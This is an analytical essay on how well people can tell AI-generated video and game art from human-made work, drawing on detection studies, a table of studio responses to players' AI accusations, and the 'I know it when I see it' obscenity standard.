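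These numbers contradict one of the conclusions in *Synthetic Realities*, which cites the many real clips labelled AI as evidence that participants had a consistent bias towards assuming clips were synthetic. Participants made even more mistakes in the other direction, accepting 43% of the generated clips as real. Half the clips were generated, but only 46% to 47% of all answers were "AI", so if anything, participants leaned slightly towards "real". A high false-positive rate doesn't by itself show bias, since someone who tossed a coin for every clip would have a rate of 50%.

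The nature clips are a partial exception, since participants called slightly more than half of the real ones AI. People may also become more suspicious once they know that some clips are generated, which is how Sarfraz and colleagues explained their result. Their experiment can't test this, because all its participants were warned. Still, none of the six studies in the table found an average lean towards "AI", and the largest sample of viewers, in *Sure Enough to Share?*, had almost no lean in either direction. People called real footage AI in these tests mainly because they couldn't tell the difference very well.

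Individuals can be strongly biased toward one answer even when the average viewer isn't. The reviewer who recognised 13.7% of the real crisis videos as real would very often accuse people on social media of posting generated video.

### When people make fewer false accusations

*Beyond Seeing Is Believing* found lower rates. Crowd workers judged 96 videos, some with manipulated sound or pictures. They rarely called an authentic video manipulated, but they missed many of the manipulations. The manipulated videos were deepfakes, in which software alters a person's face or voice in existing footage, rather than wholly generated scenes.

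The way researchers ask the question also matters. In 2023, Wegmann, Stevnsborg and colleagues showed Americans an educational video about viruses and only afterward asked whether someone had digitally altered it (*Is Seeing Believing?*, 2026). Across three experiments, only 10% to 14% of those who watched the unaltered version said yes, while 36% to 43% said they didn't know.

Most of the other tests didn't offer "I don't know" as an answer. If Wegmann's undecided viewers had been forced to choose and had split evenly, about a third of the audience would have called the untouched video altered, much as in the laboratory tests with two answers. The even split is only a guess, and "digitally altered" covers more than "AI-generated". But the comparison suggests that many false positives in forced-choice tests are guesses by people who would otherwise have answered "I don't know".

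Comparison makes the task easier too. In *Real or Synthetic?* (2026), 36 observers reliably picked the synthetic clip from a pair. Signal detection theory predicts some of this advantage. A viewer with a d′ of 1 should get 69% right when judging clips singly and 76% when choosing between two. The people who watched the trailer had no second version, filmed or generated, to compare it with.

### Looking longer and feeling sure

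More time seems to help, at least with still pictures. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, asked 165 people online to tell real portraits from AI-generated ones, and they averaged 54% correct. Quick answers were close to guesswork, and right answers began to clearly outnumber wrong ones only after about 15 seconds of looking. This doesn't prove that looking longer improves accuracy, since people may have spent longer when there was something to find. For video, Xue and colleagues cite Davodi and colleagues (2026) as evidence that performance varies with clip length.

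People watch video differently when they are trying to spot AI. Shi and colleagues tracked participants' eyes as they watched clips, first to describe them and later to identify the generated ones. On generated clips, their gaze jumped further and rested more briefly in each place during the second task. One clip showed a balloon bursting while a stick in the background turned into two. Participants looked mostly at the balloon during the first task and paid more attention to the stick during the second.

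That kind of search can find real errors, but it can also turn up harmless oddities in real footage. When the researchers asked participants about their methods, 25 described looking for things that broke the laws of physics or otherwise made no sense. The other 15 relied on a general impression, such as "Everything looks too perfect". Gizmodo's complaint about the trailer's crispness was also a general impression, though the writer then examined the shot frame by frame.

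Confidence is a poor guide to accuracy. Verasight's *AI-generated video detection inspires confidence in seven-in-ten Americans* surveyed 1,000 adults in November 2025 and found that 71% were at least somewhat confident that they could recognise AI video. In a study by Xue and colleagues, participants expected to score 61.9% on average and scored 62.5%, but the averages matched closely because overestimates and underestimates cancelled out. The lowest-scoring quarter got 45% right and felt 62% certain of their answers, while the highest-scoring quarter got 82% right and felt 67% certain.

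Participants also overestimated their rank among others by almost 13 percentile points. People who said they knew more about AI performed better, but overestimated themselves by more.

In the study, participants who were more confident than their results justified had a slight tendency to call clips human-made rather than AI-generated. Overconfidence may therefore better explain why some people wouldn't back down about the trailer than why they suspected it was AI-generated.

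### Does training help?

Training people to spot AI images has often made them more suspicious of real ones. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, 2026) reviews several attempts. Training by Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on generated faces by nearly 20 percentage points but lowered it on real faces by five. Bray and colleagues tried written checklists without examples, which made no significant difference.

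In 2024, Kamali and colleagues tested a 30-minute lesson on 32 analysts working for the US government. An expert showed them 50 AI images with typical faults, such as malformed hands and impossible shadows. The lesson also included seven real photographs with compression or focus problems, to teach the analysts that a flaw doesn't prove an image is AI-generated. Each analyst judged 40 images before the lesson and another 40 afterwards.

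The paper reports that accuracy rose by 9 points, from 72%, and that the false-positive rate fell by 14.2 points. But the calculation doesn't isolate the effect of the lesson, so it doesn't show that half an hour of teaching removed a large part of the problem.

The researchers divided the images into two sets. One group of analysts saw set A before the lesson and set B after it, and the other group saw them in the opposite order. The reported effect is the difference between the two groups' improvements. Since both groups took the lesson, any benefit they shared cancels out, and the difference mostly measures which set was easier. Averaging the improvements would instead cancel the difference in difficulty between the sets.

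Based on the paper's published coefficients, accuracy on real images fell from 67% to 63% in one group and rose from 61% to 71% in the other. The average improvement is about 3 points, not 14. On AI images it is about 8 points, so the overall gain is 5 or 6 points.

The paper's signal detection analysis, which does average the groups, is consistent with this. Sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36, while response bias (c) moved by 0.12 towards "AI", a shift small enough to be chance. Together, these changes imply that the analysts caught noticeably more fakes and made only slightly fewer false accusations. Some of the gain may also have come from practice, because no group did the second round without the lesson.

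The training probably helped a little, and there is no sign that it made analysts more suspicious of real photographs. Including flawed but genuine pictures in the lessons may have prevented that, though the experiment didn't compare lessons with and without them.

It is unclear whether such a lesson would work for video. According to the University of Florida's *Machines spot deepfake pictures better than humans* (2026), participants in a large study couldn't pick out fake faces in photographs but did better than software on fake videos. The analysts' lesson didn't cover movement, which evidently gives people extra clues.

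### From test clips to an edited trailer

None of these experiments used a big-budget game trailer, and the Humankind 2 trailer would have been easier to judge in some ways than the clips they used. It runs for more than a minute, has sound and is full of faces. In Runway's test, people scored between 58% and 65% on clips with faces, hands or human actions, but below 50% on animals and buildings. Viewers could also pause the trailer and discuss it with each other.

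Professional polish probably makes real and generated video harder to tell apart. Shi and colleagues took real clips from two sources and based a generated clip on each. Participants scored 70.8% on the set built from plain recordings of physics demonstrations, but 62.0% on the set built from professionally edited stock clips. An expensive trailer is more like the stock clips.

A longer film also offers more opportunities for a false alarm. If a viewer has a 5% chance of finding any one real scene suspicious, and judges the whole film to be generated when any scene looks wrong, the chance of at least one false alarm over nine scenes is 1 − 0.95⁹, or 37%. This assumes the viewer judges each scene independently. In practice, someone who finds the first birth convincing will probably trust the second one more, so the figure would be lower.

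The real clips in the tests mostly came from stock libraries, archives and news-like footage. None of the papers mentions choosing clips because they looked like a popular AI format. The trailer did look like one, so its false-positive rate could easily have been higher than the 28% for film and historical clips in *Synthetic Realities*. The people who posted accusations also weren't a random sample of the audience, since viewers who thought the trailer was filmed had little reason to say so until the argument began.

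The largest gap in the evidence concerns CGI. The tests offered two answers, sometimes with "uncertain" as a third, and had no separate category for real actors in front of a digital storm. A viewer who correctly notices that the storm isn't real still has to decide whether an artist or a generator made it. Wegmann and colleagues came closest to this situation when they used ordinary editing software to lay a faint ghost image over their educational video. In two experiments, 63% and 74% of viewers correctly said that someone had altered it, though that version involved no generative AI. The researchers didn't ask what kind of software the viewers had in mind.

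*Synthetic Realities* included outpainted clips, which have real footage in the middle and generated material around it. These are the closest equivalent to the narrower accusation against the trailer, that a generator supplied what surrounds the actors. Participants judged the historical outpainted clips to be AI 32% of the time, only slightly more often than the real film and historical clips (roughly 28%). The comparison is rough because there were only two outpainted historical clips.

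## How often have players' suspicions about game art been right?

Since early 2025, players have repeatedly accused studios of using generative AI in their games, and in the cases that made the news they were often right. Of the 14 accusations in the table below, six ended with the studio admitting AI use. A seventh, against *ARK: Aquatica*, was probably right too, since the trailer almost certainly came from an AI generator, though the publisher had admitted nothing when the first reports came out. In the other seven cases, five studios denied the accusation, one had not answered it three months later, and one publisher cancelled its game.

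Most of the admissions covered a few pictures or lines of text, so players who said "this is AI" were often right about part of a game or trailer, but less often about all of it.

| Game or trailer | Clue | Response | Evidence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Anno 117* (2025) | Missing arms and warped clothes in a loading screen | Ubisoft called the image a placeholder | The image; Ubisoft's statement | Admitted, art replaced |
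| *The Alters* (June 2025) | Text on in-game screens; translations | 11 Bit Studios explained both | Text in the released game | Admitted |
| *1666: Amsterdam* (June 2026) | Nonsensical buttons, mismatched stitching | Panache blamed "early versions" | The images; Panache's statement | Admitted, new art promised |
| *Fallen* | Slick, lifeless look | Founder admitted 2D placeholders | Founder's statement | Admitted in part |
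| Level-5 showcase (September 2026) | Inconsistent backgrounds | Chief executive apologised | Chief executive's statement | Admitted |
| *RuneScape*, "Dragon Slayer 2" (October 2026) | Six fingers; a knight in trainers | Jagex blamed an outside partner | The faults themselves | Conceded, trailer withdrawn |
| *ARK: Aquatica* (March 2025) | Vanishing fish, bending limbs | None in the first day | The faults themselves | Almost certainly generated |
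| *Little Droid* (April 2025) | Look of the cover art | Denial | Earlier versions of the art | Credible denial |
| *James Pond Legacy* (August 2026) | Odd hands, uniform matte finish | Denial | Account of the art process | Disputed |
| *Graveyard Keeper 2* (2026) | Uncanny key art | Denial | Co-founder's word | Unverified denial |
| *World of Warcraft: Forever* videos (October 2026) | No specific fault reported | Denial | Word of two employees | Unverified denial |
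| *Axion 1986* | Trailer seemed too good for a tiny team | Denial | Developers' word | Unverified denial |
| *Stellar Blade: Blood Rain* trailer (June 2026) | Chinese characters that don't exist | No answer | Signs in the trailer | Unresolved |
| *Postal: Bullet Paradise* (December 2025) | Suspect voices and artwork | Publisher cancelled the game | The trailer | Cancelled |

### From one loading screen to most of a trailer

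The smallest admission concerned *Anno 117*, Ubisoft's city-building game set in the Roman Empire. A critic at the games site Aftermath found a loading screen showing people with missing arms, strange hands and warped clothes. Aftermath's *[This Is Where My Anno 117 Impressions Were Going To Go]* recounts that so many players had already posted about the picture that Ubisoft had put out a statement. The company said the picture was an AI-generated placeholder that had slipped through review into the finished game, and it showed a replacement. It added that its artists use AI tools for "iterations, prototyping, and exploration". The critic had found the other loading screens odd too, but had taken them for unfinished sketches.

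In *The Alters*, a science-fiction survival game by 11 Bit Studios, players found AI-generated placeholder text on in-game screens. They also found AI translations in some side content, which the studio attributed to a lack of time. The studio said the material made up 0.3% of the game's text, according to Aftermath's *I'm Getting Real Tired Of Not Being Able To Trust* (2025).

*1666: Amsterdam* went further, because AI images also appeared in its advertising. Panache Digital Games, whose founder Patrice Désilets helped create *Assassin's Creed*, announced the game in June 2026 and released a playable prologue the same week. Aftermath's *1666* (2026) pointed to buttons and stitching that made no sense in the key art, the main picture used to promote a game. *1666 Amsterdam dev apologizes for AI in prologue demo* (Gerblick, 2026) reported on 10 June that Panache had apologized and promised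 that the full game would contain no AI-generated assets. The studio said "early versions" of some pictures had ended up in the prologue, including character portraits, and in marketing material.

Two journalists disputed how Panache described this. PC Gamer's *Once again players are right to suspect AI was used* objected that the studio still used AI to make the game, even if it replaced the pictures later. Aftermath refused to believe that a whole team had looked at the key art before release and forgotten to replace it. That doubt is reasonable, but it is based on how studios normally work, and nobody from the team has publicly confirmed it.

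Viewers also suspected that the trailer for *Fallen*, an action game about an angel fighting through hell, was made with AI. One streamer called *Fallen* the "most AI" video game they had ever seen. Brooke Burgess, the founder of Superboo Studios, replied that the trailer was an early pitch meant for investors. According to Kotaku, Burgess admitted that it contained AI-generated placeholders, "specifically some 2D test assets", but said that the gameplay was real and ran in Unreal Engine, a standard tool for building games. The viewers were right that the trailer contained generated art, but the claim that the gameplay was real rests on Burgess's word.

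The Japanese studio Level-5 admitted to more after viewers of a September 2026 livestream about new *Professor Layton* and *Yo-kai Watch* games pointed to inconsistencies in the backgrounds. Akihiro Hino, the chief executive, confirmed that the studio had used generative AI "in a wide variety of ways" to make the presentation more spectacular. GamesRadar+'s *I deeply apologize*, which relies on machine translations of his post, reports him saying that people had created the characters and settings, that AI mainly converted existing artwork into forms such as 3D models, and that no AI-generated data goes into released games, a claim that viewers of the livestream could not have checked.

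The *RuneScape* case concerned a trailer for "Dragon Slayer 2", a new quest in the long-running online game. One shot showed a knight with six fingers, and another showed a knight who seemed to be wearing modern trainers. GamesRadar+'s *RuneScape devs take down trailer, apologize to players* reports that the studio, Jagex, had promised in January 2026 to keep generative AI out of "any asset that a player can touch, hear or feel". Jagex took the trailer down within days. In VGC's *RuneScape studio pulls trailer, says a partner broke its anti-AI rule* (2026), marketing director Alec Sween says that a trusted outside partner made the trailer after explicitly confirming that it would not use generative AI.

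Jagex was still investigating when it apologised, and Sween gave the sixth finger as the reason, calling it "pretty hard to explain away". This is slightly weaker evidence than a confession, because the company relied on the same clue as the players. But the studio had good reason to defend the trailer if it could. It also had a recent precedent, as the clothing company 100 Thieves had apologised a week earlier for using AI in a concept piece for a *RuneScape* collaboration.

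The trailer for *ARK: Aquatica* had the most visible AI and the least explanation. Besides the vanishing fish and bending limbs, Windows Central noted a narrator who sounded like an AI voice generator. The opening shots appeared to come from a working game engine, but the site thought everything after them was generated. It published its report 19 hours after the trailer went up, before the publisher, Snail Games USA, had clarified how much AI it had used. The faults were clear enough that the conclusion was safe without an admission.

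Studios may have used more AI art than they admitted. They tended to confirm what players had already found and to call it a placeholder, an early version or somebody else's work. Those explanations may well be true, since teams do use temporary art and hire outside companies. But a studio with more to hide would give the same explanations, and outsiders can't tell the difference from a public statement.

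### How much the denials are worth

The strongest denial came from Stamina Zero, the studio behind *Little Droid*. In April 2025 PlayStation's YouTube channel published the game's launch trailer, and commenters wrote that AI art had "ruined" an interesting game. They were reacting to the cover art, which served as the video's thumbnail. Lana Ro, a developer at the studio, told The Guardian that a real person had made it and that the team knew the artist (*A real issue*, 2025). The developers also publicly showed earlier versions of the picture. Most accused studios offer less evidence than this. The earlier versions don't prove that a person made the art, but there is no comparable evidence that it was AI-generated.

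System 3 tried the same approach for *The James Pond Legacy*, a collection of old platform games, and made matters worse. The trailer appeared in August 2026, shortly before Gamescom. In *People With Eyes Accuse System 3 Devs Of Using Gen AI*, Parrish (2026) complained of strange hands and a dull, matte finish that made every 3D picture look alike. Some people suspected that the song was generated too. The studio temporarily closed the comments, then said it had used no generative AI in the trailer or the character artwork. It also published an account of how its artists had turned one character, a cow called the Bovine Bomber, from a few pixels into a 3D figure.

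Critics searched that account for mistakes. The original cow's arm ends in a cannon shaped like a milk container, but in the "manually redrawn" version it ends in an ordinary science-fiction blaster. One critic argued that a human artist would have understood the joke. The change suggests AI use, but an artist working from a tiny, blocky picture could have missed the joke or simplified the design on purpose. System 3's denial is categorical and comes with supporting material, so it appears stronger than most. But the material didn't explain the faults that people had found, and the case remains disputed.

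Only a co-founder's word supports the denial that *Graveyard Keeper 2* uses AI. When Lazy Bear Games announced this sequel about running a medieval cemetery, some players thought its key art looked uncanny and AI-generated. They also knew that Slava Cherkasov, the co-founder and chief technology officer, often posted enthusiastically about AI and had used ChatGPT to make pictures inspired by the first game. PC Gamer's *Graveyard Keeper devs respond as players make AI accusations* quotes a reply from a Reddit account that the studio's posts link to Cherkasov. The reply said that the team wasn't using AI in the game and had about eight artists, and that Cherkasov's experiments were unrelated to it.

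Cherkasov should know how the studio works, and being open about the experiments makes the denial more credible. But Cherkasov said that other people make the art, and the reply included no sketches or working files. One player was satisfied, another preferred to wait for the finished game, and a third claimed to be good at spotting AI and saw none. The laboratory tests showed that such confidence is a poor guide, whether people think they see AI or not.

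Blizzard's denial for its *World of Warcraft: Forever* advertisements was broader but equally unsupported. In October 2026 the company's digital marketing manager responded to the suggestion of AI use with "a big hell nah". The manager said that staff wrote the scripts and edited the footage, and that the manager attended weekly recording sessions with the voice actors. A colleague extended the denial to all the social media content they make. GamesRadar+'s *Accused of using AI in World of Warcraft* called the allegations unfounded based on those posts. It doesn't mention any specific fault that viewers had found, so there was little for Blizzard to rebut. Both employees were close to the work, and their claim was specific enough that a colleague could have contradicted it.

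The makers of *Axion 1986* say viewers took their trailer for AI slop because they couldn't believe four people had made it. They describe themselves as veterans with 20 years of experience at companies including Sony and Disney, and say the accusation lost them press coverage. Creative Bloq's *How should game developers respond to AI art accusations?* relays their account from Reddit. Their experience would explain the trailer's quality, but nothing else supports their denial.

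The *RuneScape* trailer shows how an honest denial can be wrong. Jagex had a rule against generative AI and an explicit assurance from its partner. Without the errors in the knight's fingers and footwear, the studio would presumably have told anyone who asked that the trailer contained no AI, and would have believed it. Any studio that hires others to make its trailer, as Amplitude did for *Humankind 2*, runs the same risk. Denials from the artists who did the work are therefore better evidence than denials from the studio that hired them.

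### The unresolved case of Stellar Blade: Blood Rain

In June 2026, the South Korean studio Shift Up announced *Stellar Blade: Blood Rain*, the sequel to a popular 2024 action game. Viewers soon noticed that signs in the trailer contained Chinese characters that don't exist. Kotaku (2026) reported that others found some of the buildings nonsensical, and its own writer thought the windows in the key art looked wrong. The site asked Shift Up for comment but did not immediately hear back.

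The signs are a good clue. An artist who types a sign in a Chinese font can misuse a character but can hardly invent one, because the font contains only characters that somebody has designed. Someone who can't read Chinese could invent one by mistake when drawing a sign by hand. A studio might also invent characters deliberately for a fictional city, or use scribbles as temporary decoration. Push Square's *Stellar Blade* (2026) noted that the game was at a very early stage, so the signs might change. But it also reported that Shift Up had travelled to Chongqing, China, to take reference photos. The studio therefore probably had plenty of real signs to copy, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

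On 31 July the studio published a music video in which the game's heroine, Evie, sings and dances. People often confuse it with the June trailer. Viewers didn't have to guess whether the music video used AI, because the studio disclosed it. GamesRadar+'s *Following Stellar Blade* reports that fine print at the end said the video had been "regenerated with AI support", and the technology site tbreak also found a disclosure on YouTube. Hyung-tae Kim, the chief executive, defended the video, saying that human artists had spent more than a year designing Evie and that the AI was only "rendering and presenting" the character.

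The music video lends some support to the June accusation. PC Gamer's *Stellar Blade boss completely misses the point of why people are upset* (2026) describes garbled writing on the video's walls and vending machines, and parts of Evie's suit that appear and disappear. Shift Up was therefore willing to promote this game with generated imagery, and the garbled writing in that imagery is much like the signs in the trailer. That makes AI a more plausible source for those signs, but a different team using different methods may have made the trailer.

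The video also included "behind-the-scenes" shots of a film crew in Shift Up T-shirts, which tbreak reports were synthetic too. The main public evidence for the *Humankind 2* shoot is similar footage of a crew at work, though outsiders can check with the studio in Sofia whether that shoot took place.

In September DongKi Lee, the chief technology officer, said that Shift Up would separate "experimental content" from game-related material. According to Zotomayor (2026), in *Stellar Blade*, Lee was addressing the music video. His promise might suggest that the studio regards the June trailer as ordinary game material, but he did not say how it was made. The accusation against the trailer therefore remains unresolved, despite the admission about the music video.

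The dispute over *Postal: Bullet Paradise* ended sooner, but it also left unclear whether the suspicions were right. Its publisher, Running with Scissors, cancelled the game two days after announcing it in December 2025, following accusations of heavy AI use. Push Square's *AI accusations have killed a PS5 PS4 game* (2025) said that the voices and the art outside the gameplay seemed suspect. But the publisher had a reason to drop an unpopular game whether or not the accusations were true, so the cancellation isn't an admission.

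### Did checkable defects make better evidence?

Accusations were right much more often when they pointed to a fault that anyone could confirm by pausing the picture, such as a sixth finger or a false written character, than when they said that the whole thing looked lifeless, uncanny or too polished.

| Basis of the accusation | Admitted or conceded | Denied | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkable defect | 5 | 1 | 2 |
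| General impression | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Players pointed to specific defects in *Anno 117*, *The Alters*, *1666: Amsterdam*, *RuneScape* and a Level-5 stream, and the studios admitted using AI in all five cases. Players also pointed to defects in *James Pond Legacy*, where the accusation was denied, and in *ARK: Aquatica* and *Blood Rain*, where it went unanswered. *Fallen* is the only case in which a studio confirmed a suspicion based on a general impression. A few of these classifications are debatable. Viewers of Level-5's stream complained of vague "background inconsistencies", and critics of *James Pond Legacy* cited both its hands and its finish.

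Among the 11 cases where the studio answered, a split at least this favourable to defects would arise by chance about 7% of the time (31 of 462 possible arrangements). With so few cases, moving one would change that figure considerably. Still, there is good reason to expect the pattern.

In conventional CGI, a fish stays in the scene until an artist removes it, and a hand built with five fingers keeps them from shot to shot. An AI generator doesn't work from 3D models like these, so objects can vanish or gain parts. Painters usually make mistakes with proportion, perspective or light. They know that a button fastens a coat, and they would notice if they put trainers on a medieval knight. A fault is strong evidence of AI use when generators produce it often and people hardly ever do. A glossy or lifeless look is weaker evidence because human artists can produce it too.

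Part of the difference, however, may come from how studios respond. The sixth finger in Jagex's picture made AI use hard to deny. A studio that had used AI without leaving such a mark could deny it, and the table would list the case as an unverified denial. Accusations that cite defects would then look more accurate than those that don't, even if both kinds were equally accurate. Journalists may also widen the difference by looking for a picture's worst fault after the studio has confessed, so that an accusation that began as a hunch is reported as if it had been based on a specific defect, such as a fault in the buttons.

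People can also spot a real fault and be wrong about its cause. Human artists miscount fingers, reuse the wrong texture and misread old artwork, and the dispute over the Bovine Bomber's arm was about whether an artist could have made such a mistake. The number of independent faults therefore matters. A knight's extra finger might be one tired artist's mistake, but the trainers in another shot make that explanation much less likely.

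Accusers sometimes relied on a person's reputation as well as on the picture. In January 2026 Shift Up's chief executive had said that AI could let one person do the work of 100, which Kotaku expected to bring the new game extra scrutiny. Cherkasov's posts brought similar scrutiny to *Graveyard Keeper 2*. Such remarks are a sensible reason to look more closely, since an enthusiast is more likely than an opponent to use the tools, but they don't prove that a particular picture is AI-generated. Neither studio has confirmed the accusation against it.

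Most of the published complaints about the *Humankind 2* trailer concerned crispness, blur and the lens, so they belong with the general impressions rather than the checkable faults. Checkable faults may be getting rarer. In 2025, Aftermath complained that AI content once obvious at a glance could now take days or weeks to discover. Crude mistakes still happen, as the six-fingered knight showed more than a year later, but they may increasingly expose only careless users of AI.

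### Why the list gives no error rate

The seven probable successes among the 14 accusations are a minimum. If every denial were false and both open cases involved AI, all 14 accusations would be right. If we accept the best-supported denial, for *Little Droid*, the maximum falls to 13. The list is therefore compatible with any success rate from 50% to 93%, and that range doesn't account for how the cases were selected.

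News coverage probably favours accusations that turn out to be right, because journalists are more likely to report an apology from a well-known studio than an accusation that fades after three comments. If players made 100 accusations and half were correct, but journalists reported 40 of the correct ones and 10 of the mistaken ones, readers would see players proved right 80% of the time. The headline of PC Gamer's article on *1666: Amsterdam* begins "Once again players are right", and a reader who sees several like it will naturally think that players are usually right.

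Some coverage has the opposite effect. The Guardian and Creative Bloq both wrote about developers who said they had been wrongly accused, and the argument over *Humankind 2* was large enough to make its making-of newsworthy. Small studios, such as the one that made *Axion 1986*, get less attention unless somebody collects their stories. Nobody knows which of these effects is larger.

The list leaves out AI use that no one noticed. Aftermath's critic, who strongly opposes generative AI, played *The Alters* without spotting any, having skipped the text on the screens and played in English. The same article says that *Clair Obscur: Expedition 33*, one of the most praised games of 2025, appeared to launch with some AI-generated art that its makers then quietly removed. Anyone who looked only after the removal would have found no trace of that art in the game.

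Studios sometimes disclose AI use themselves, so these cases don't show whether players can spot it. The *Tomb Raider* remake became controversial in June 2026 because of a notice on Steam, which requires developers to disclose some uses of generative AI. The extent of the use was still unclear, because the notice suggested that people had reworked AI-generated assets for the game, while the studio's statement seemed to suggest otherwise, according to *‘Tomb Raider’ Remake Developed Using Some AI, Everyone Freaks, Crystal Dynamics Responds*.

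These gaps prevent any comparison with the laboratory tests, where researchers knew the origin of every clip. Calculating a false-positive rate for game trailers requires the total number of human-made trailers, and calculating a hit rate requires the total number containing AI. A list of accusations provides neither total because it leaves out the trailers that nobody accused.

A better measurement could cover every trailer at a single show. Researchers would record what viewers suspected before any studio commented, then find out how each trailer was made. Gamescom 2026 would have been suitable, since Zwiezen reports that games using generative AI appeared there alongside *Humankind 2*. Finding out how the trailers were made would be the hardest step, because for most of them only their makers know.

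## Is "you know it when you see it" a dangerous standard?

Viewers can judge from a trailer alone whether it looks bad. They are much worse at judging whether someone used generative AI to make it, and the word "slop" makes the two judgments easy to confuse. At the error rates in the largest laboratory test, a viewer who called a trailer AI would be right about 23% of the time if a tenth of all trailers were AI-generated, and about 73% of the time if half were. Agreement among thousands of viewers is weaker evidence than it might seem, because they may all be reacting to the same features of the picture.

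### Gizmodo's argument

Gizmodo made its case informally, but the argument has a clear structure:

1. Generated video has mostly lost its obvious faults, such as extra fingers. What still sets it apart from filmed video is a vague sense that something is off.
2. Filmed video can also feel off, for reasons unconnected with AI.
3. Buyers suspect that almost anything advertised to them is AI-generated, and they avoid it if they think so.
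4. People who judge by that feeling will therefore condemn some makers who used no AI.

The claim about obvious faults is too strong, since the six-fingered *RuneScape* knight appeared more than a month after the article. When an image still has such faults, viewers can point to them as evidence rather than rely on a feeling alone.

The claim that filmed work can feel wrong has better support, some of it from the article's own comparison with *The Hobbit*. Peter Jackson shot that film at 48 frames a second, twice the usual rate for cinema. The Gizmodo writer remembered it as technically good but disconcerting, a big-budget film that looked like a telenovela, and offered this as an analogy for AI video. The comparison also shows how the standard can fail. Viewers were right that something about the film was unusual, but it came out in 2012, when nobody could have generated it with AI.

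Any standard that sometimes errs will hurt some innocent people, whom Gizmodo called "collateral damage". It said this was already happening to writers, including those who like em dashes, and that others would eventually face the same accusations. Whether the standard is dangerous also depends on how many honest makers people would wrongly accuse for every AI user they caught, and Gizmodo gave no figures.

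The article came out about a week before BETC said the film contained no generative AI. Gizmodo conceded that there "could well be" some, so it used the trailer only as a conditional example. If the makers had used none, it argued, they had done everything right and were accused anyway. The later denials strengthen the example, but the argument doesn't depend on it, because other filmed work can look strange too.

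### Justice Stewart's phrase

The phrase comes from an American obscenity case. According to Today in Civil Liberties History's *Pornography?*, Ohio authorities seized Louis Malle's film *Les Amants* (*The Lovers*) at a cinema in Cleveland Heights in November 1959. A court convicted the manager, Nico Jacobellis, of possessing and exhibiting an obscene film. The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction on 22 June 1964. Justice William Brennan wrote that the justices had watched the film and the state objected almost entirely to one love scene in the last reel.

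Justice Potter Stewart agreed with the result but gave his own reasons, which CBLDF's *Obscenity Case Files* (2013) reproduces. He thought the Constitution allowed criminal obscenity laws to cover only "hard-core pornography". He declined to define the term and doubted he could ever do so intelligibly. "But I know it when I see it," he wrote, and he concluded that the film in the case "is not that".

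People now mostly use the phrase to accuse, but Stewart used it to clear someone. He had already limited convictions to extreme material. Not defining the boundary did Jacobellis no harm, because Stewart thought the film was clearly on the safe side of it. A viewer who applied the same caution to trailers would call one AI only when the case was unmistakable, not when it merely looked odd.

Stewart's phrase was never the Court's official test. He wrote separately in *Jacobellis v. State of Ohio*, and only one other justice, Arthur Goldberg, joined even the lead opinion, by Brennan (1964). According to MTSU's *Jacobellis v. Ohio*, Stewart later complained that the line might become his epitaph.

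The comparison with AI has a more basic problem. Obscenity is a judgment about what a work shows, and Stewart could see everything he needed for that judgment on the screen. Whether someone used AI is a fact about how the work was made. Suppose a crew films ten seconds of a storm and a generator produces identical footage. Both clips are obscene or neither is, since they show the same thing, but viewers couldn't tell by looking which one was AI-generated.

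Two judges who disagree about whether *Les Amants* is obscene may know all the same facts and draw the line in different places, but if two viewers disagree about whether a generator made the sky in a trailer, one of them is wrong about what happened at the effects company. The look of the sky may still be evidence, but someone has to measure how reliable it is.

### Two meanings of "slop"

"Slop" meant soft mud in the 1700s and later came to mean anything of little value, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune (2025). Merriam-Webster made it the word of the year for 2025. Its new definition is "digital content of low quality", usually produced in quantity with AI. The Cambridge Dictionary's 2025 definition covers very low-quality content on the internet, "especially when it is created by artificial intelligence". The American Dialect Society also chose "slop" as its word of the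 year. *ADS 2025 Word of the Year (WOTY)* (2026) defines it as low-quality, high-quantity content, "most typically produced by generative AI". The society also recognised compounds such as "friend slop", a dismissive name for cheap games that people play with friends.

Under the Cambridge and Dialect Society definitions, slop must be of poor quality but is only typically made with AI, so a clumsy trailer that artists made entirely by hand could come close to qualifying. But people who hear the word tend to assume AI was involved. By 2025, according to the American Name Society's *"Slop" is the American Dialect Society's 2025 Word of the Year*, "slop" no longer needed "AI" in front of it, because the AI context was often understood.

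Some scholars count only AI-generated work as slop. Klincewicz, Alfano and Ebrahimi Fard (2025), in *Slopaganda*, a paper on AI and propaganda, define slop as "unwanted AI-generated content", which doesn't directly address quality. *Why Slop Matters* (2026) lists three typical features of slop: it looks competent but lacks substance, takes far less effort to make than it would without AI, and can be mass-produced. Only the lack of substance could be visible in the work itself. If the companies' account of the *Humankind 2* shoot is right, a crew of about 150 spent ten days preparing and filming one short trailer, so it isn't slop in terms of effort or mass production, however it looks.

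Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, treated slop mainly as a matter of quality. They asked three professional copy-editors to label news articles and short answers to questions as slop or not. Their instructions warned that AI writing isn't automatically sloppy and that human writing can be. The editors agreed about as often as they would have by chance. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, the three pairs scored −0.12, 0.01 and 0.11. A measure better suited to uncommon labels gave 0.07 to 0.21, which is still poor.

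The editors often highlighted the same faulty passages, with overlap scores between 0.64 and 0.80, but they disagreed about whether those faults made the whole text slop. So a verdict on quality is partly subjective even when it rests on visible faults. The test used text, so it can't show how well people would agree about trailers.

Ordinary users mix the two meanings. In *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, Li and Banks (2026) analysed 516 Reddit posts and comments that mentioned "AI slop". They coded 108 for visual faults such as merged bodies and garbled signs, and 35 for objections to AI origin itself. In one discussion, users liked the message of a generated picture about accepting transgender children but wanted a human artist to redraw it. Another user praised a video of Donald Trump swimming in a fish tank as "high-quality AI Slop", which would be a contradiction if slop had to be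 bad. Others defended AI videos they enjoyed as too good to count as slop.

Because the researchers searched for "AI slop", their sample can't show how often people apply "slop" to human work. It does show that people can use "AI slop" to complain about the picture, its origin, or both. Li and Banks also propose "uncanny of provenance" for the unease people feel when they can't tell who made something. Some viewers of the *Humankind 2* trailer may have felt this too, and once someone had raised the question of AI, the doubt could have made the trailer seem stranger.

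### From "this looks wrong" to "this is AI"

Complaints about how the trailer looked turned into claims that it was made with AI. TweakTown wrote that "generally off-putting visuals" had helped make people suspect AI. Gizmodo observed that almost everyone now associates an uncanny look with AI. But people can find a film off-putting for many reasons, most of which would apply equally to films made before generative AI.

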